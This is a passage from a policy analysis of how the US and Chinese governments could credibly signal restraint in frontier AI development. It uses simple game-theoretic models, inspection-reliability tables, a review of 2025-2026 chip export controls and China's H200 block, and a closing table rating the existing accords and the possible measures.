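A pause is easy to fake if companies were going to stop anyway, for instance to wait for new chips. Researchers could also keep working on better training methods and use them as soon as the pause ended. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 under an informal moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A series that large takes time to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started during the moratorium.

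A cap on computing power set above the largest training run that companies have planned would not require them to change their plans. Even a strict cap becomes less restrictive as researchers learn to get more from the same computing power.

### Enacting binding domestic limits

A law that capped training runs, or required a licence for the largest, would make it harder for a government to abandon restraint. Repealing the law would involve a political fight, which would also warn the rival. A government seeking a lead would therefore lose the ability to change course quickly and quietly.

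In the United States, a statute binds a president more tightly than a regulation does. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip exports, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, then formally rescinded it in November 2026. Repealing an act of Congress would have been much harder. A Chinese law with the same wording would be a weaker signal, because China's legislature seldom obstructs the leadership and its courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

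A national-security exception would be an obvious way to cheat. Patell and Guest describe how American law lets a president, in extraordinary circumstances, inform only eight leading members of Congress about a covert operation. The president can extend this restriction after 180 days, so the rest of Congress could remain uninformed indefinitely. A cap with a similar exception might bind commercial laboratories but allow a secret state project, which would worry a rival far more.

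Suppose a president signed a cap into law because voters were angry about AI. Observers would learn less about his own preferences than if he had signed it against public opinion, but the law would restrict American companies just as much.

### Trading a chip advantage for checks

The United States could let China buy better chips in return for inspections or a shared cap on training. Delivered chips would be a sunk cost, since Washington could stop later shipments but not recall earlier ones. An administration that wanted to keep its lead would be giving part of it away, while one that preferred restraint would be giving up something it valued less. Washington could still cheat by selling chips that were about to become obsolete, and Beijing could take the chips and then obstruct the inspectors.

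Patell and Guest propose a version based on reducible costs. The United States would house a large number of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over, and its companies would use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its commitment, but Washington would lose very little as long as it kept its word. Patell and Guest had a different commitment in mind, but the same arrangement could enforce a cap on training.

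They list three difficulties with escrow, in which a third party holds a country's assets. If the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could comply until then and break the agreement the next day, so they suggest using chips that stay abroad indefinitely. The stake also has to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough for Congress to accept. And a country with very powerful AI might take its property back by force, though it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time.

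Washington gave up some of its chip advantage in January 2026 but didn't ask for limits on Chinese AI in return. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau and began judging each application separately. The conditions capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users, but they did not limit the models that buyers could train.

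Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that depending on American hardware could discourage Chinese companies from developing their own, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). A government seeking a lead could sell chips for that reason.

### The power-shift problem

All these acts face the *power shift* problem, because a government that behaves well while it is weak may not do so once AI has made it strong. Patell and Guest analyse it for their own kind of "restraint", a promise not to use AI to threaten a rival's survival, which doesn't limit development. The reasoning carries over, though, and a simplified version of their model shows how it works:

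1. A government is on course for an overwhelming advantage from AI. It can pay for a signal that it means no harm.
2. Its rival sees whether it has paid, and either starts a war to stop it or waits. War costs each side 10.
3. If the rival waits, the government gains the advantage. An aggressive government would gain 50 by using it against the rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing.

Suppose the rival will attack unless it sees the signal, and war would cost either government 10. The restrained government will pay up to 10 for the signal. The aggressive government will pay up to 60, because it also gains 50 afterwards. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one too. So a sunk cost can't separate the two, and Patell and Guest prove that this holds for any numbers. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the government pays them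 whether or not it later attacks.

Penalties that apply only if the government breaks its word work better. If the penalty for misusing the advantage is more than 50, even an aggressive government will leave the advantage unused. Both types would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival would be safe but would not learn which type it faced.

Such a penalty would separate the types only if the aggressive government preferred a war now to an advantage it couldn't use, perhaps because it feared that the rival would catch up. With these numbers, the penalty would also have to be at least 60. Large penalties are hard to arrange because a fine that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and voters or allies might have little influence over a government that no longer needed them.

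### How reliable inspections would have to be

Unlike a promise about later conduct, limits on development can keep a government from gaining a lead. With the earlier values, a restraint-preferring government gains 7 from being believed, while a lead-seeking government gains the difference between its own lead and a race, which it values at 3. If the signal is a cap with inspectors, either type loses secrets worth 4 to them. A lead-seeking government that cheats gets its lead if the inspectors miss it, but if they catch it, the rival resumes development and the result is a race.

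| Value the lead-seeking government puts on its lead | Its gain if it cheats and gets away with it | Sunk cost that would deter it | Chance of getting away with it that would deter it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | Over 7 | Under 57% |
| 50 | 47 | Over 47 | Under 9% |
| 200 | 197 | Over 197 | Under 2% |

The restraint-preferring government will never accept a cost above 7, so a sunk cost that is the same for both types cannot separate them in any row. Inspections still can, because they cost the restraint-preferring government 4 however large the prize is. But as the prize grows, inspectors must miss less for this to work.

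These figures assume that the lead-seeking government is certain a lead would be worth 200. If it saw only a one-in-ten chance of that, and otherwise expected to gain nothing, its average gain from successful cheating would be about 20. Inspectors who caught four cheats in five would then be just about good enough. Patell and Guest also expect doubt to help, because a rival that isn't sure an overwhelming advantage is possible needs less reassurance.

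The table also leaves out lead-seeking governments that prefer mutual restraint to a race, which might simply obey a well-inspected cap.

Nobody can yet inspect AI development this reliably. Patell and Guest describe the technology for verifying AI capabilities as relatively nascent. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that developing such methods should be a priority. Without them, he expects companies and militaries to cut more corners on safety for fear of being overtaken.

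### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, at the expense of its own chip companies. Chinese companies partly avoided the restrictions by renting American chips in other countries' data centres.

Under a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 16 November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and those already serving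 such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

The cost to American companies is substantial. Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200 chips at about $27,000 each by the end of 2025, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. That comes to about $54 billion. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, worth about $19 billion at that price, so the orders are a better measure of the market's size than of the sales Nvidia would have made.

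A restraint-preferring government might accept this cost too, because it dreads the rival's lead and might want something to trade for a Chinese limit. But the controls suit a lead-seeking government better, since they slow only the rival. If 90% of the 700 lead-seeking governments in the earlier example would impose them, and half of the 300 restraint-preferring ones, then 150 of the 780 governments with controls would prefer restraint. The observer's estimate of the chance that a government prefers restraint would fall from 30% to 19%. The percentages are guesses, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would raise the estimate.

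The details of the November rule support this reading. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had given his New York speech on the AI dialogue six days earlier. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He evidently saw no conflict between the dialogue and the chip restrictions.

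An administration that wanted to cap training by American companies could also adapt much of the rule, although it restricts only customers from countries such as China. The rule defines a threshold in computing power, counts linked sites together, and requires suppliers to investigate who ultimately owns a data centre's customers.

American controls are fairly easy to reverse, as the January easing showed. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also suspended, for one year, a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. A control is therefore better evidence of what Washington wants now than of what it will want in two years.

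### Chinese acts of comparable cost

Beijing has gone further than Washington in denying advanced chips to Chinese companies. In January 2026, days after the United States cleared the H200 for export, Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials told technology firms not to buy it unless they had to. TradingPedia quoted a source who called this "basically a ban for now", though the authorities were considering exceptions for research and universities.

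The cost fell on China's own frontier AI. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the weaker chip that Washington had previously allowed. According to an analyst cited by BGR, around 60% of China's leading models depended on Nvidia hardware. This looks more like frontier restraint than anything else either government has done, because China kept powerful chips from its own laboratories while the United States was willing to sell them.

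A government seeking the lead in AI would have good reasons to ban foreign chips. A ban gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, and China would need its own chips to take the lead without American permission. Beijing could also have been protecting itself against security flaws or seeking leverage in trade talks. The sources did not know which motive mattered most, and Beijing gave no explanation. A government that wanted credit for restraint would probably have described the ban as restraint and invited Washington to reciprocate. So although the ban was costly, it is weak evidence that Beijing prefers restraint.

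China also restricted its own exports in 2025, when it responded to American tariffs by controlling sales of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In June 2026 it put 10 American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*). These measures cost Chinese exporters sales, but they show a willingness to fight over trade and very little about AI.

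After the November chip rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* noted that the truce on rare earths would expire on 10 January 2027, so an obvious option for Beijing is to let it lapse and restrict exports. That would cost China some export revenue and make it look as though the United States had more to lose by pressing its demands, but it would not restrict either country's AI laboratories.

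### What the leaders said about slowing down

In September 2026, just after the Washington summit, Trump ruled out a slowdown. CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. Even if he was right about China, that would not show whether China would accept limits itself, because any country that is behind would like the leader to slow down.

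Chinese statements are less direct. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control, which does not commit China to slowing down or speeding up. But Chinese policy favours rapid adoption. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are for adoption, so a country could in principle meet them without training the most capable models.

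### Rating the accords and the alternatives

The ratings below are judgements. "Cost" means the cost to the acting government and its companies. The accords come first, then the costly acts the two governments have taken, then the acts they could take.

| Act | Cost | Difference in cost between types | Relevance to frontier restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing to hold talks | Very low | Almost none | Low |
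| Joining the incident channel | Very low | Almost none | Low |
| Lima pledge on nuclear decisions | Low, though higher for China than for the US | Almost none | Very low |
| Co-sponsoring the UN resolutions | Very low | Almost none | Very low |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Low, unless it covers every military decision | Small | Low |
| Announcing "joint guardrails" | None until somebody defines them | None so far | Unknown |
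| US chip export controls | High | Moderate, but cheaper for a lead-seeking government | High, but as evidence against restraint |
| China's block on the H200 | High | Small | Low, because the likely motives are industrial |
| China's rare-earth controls | Moderate | Almost none | Very low |
| Publishing clusters and training plans | Moderate | Small unless the rival can find omissions | Moderate |
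| Admitting foreign inspectors | High | Large if they enforce a limit, otherwise small | High if they enforce a limit |
| Capping or pausing the largest training runs | High, and rising with time | Large if long and verified, small if brief | Very high |
| Enacting binding domestic limits | Moderate to high | Large if hard to repeal and free of secret exceptions | High |
| Trading a chip advantage for checks | High | Large if the chips are still valuable | High if the checks cover training |
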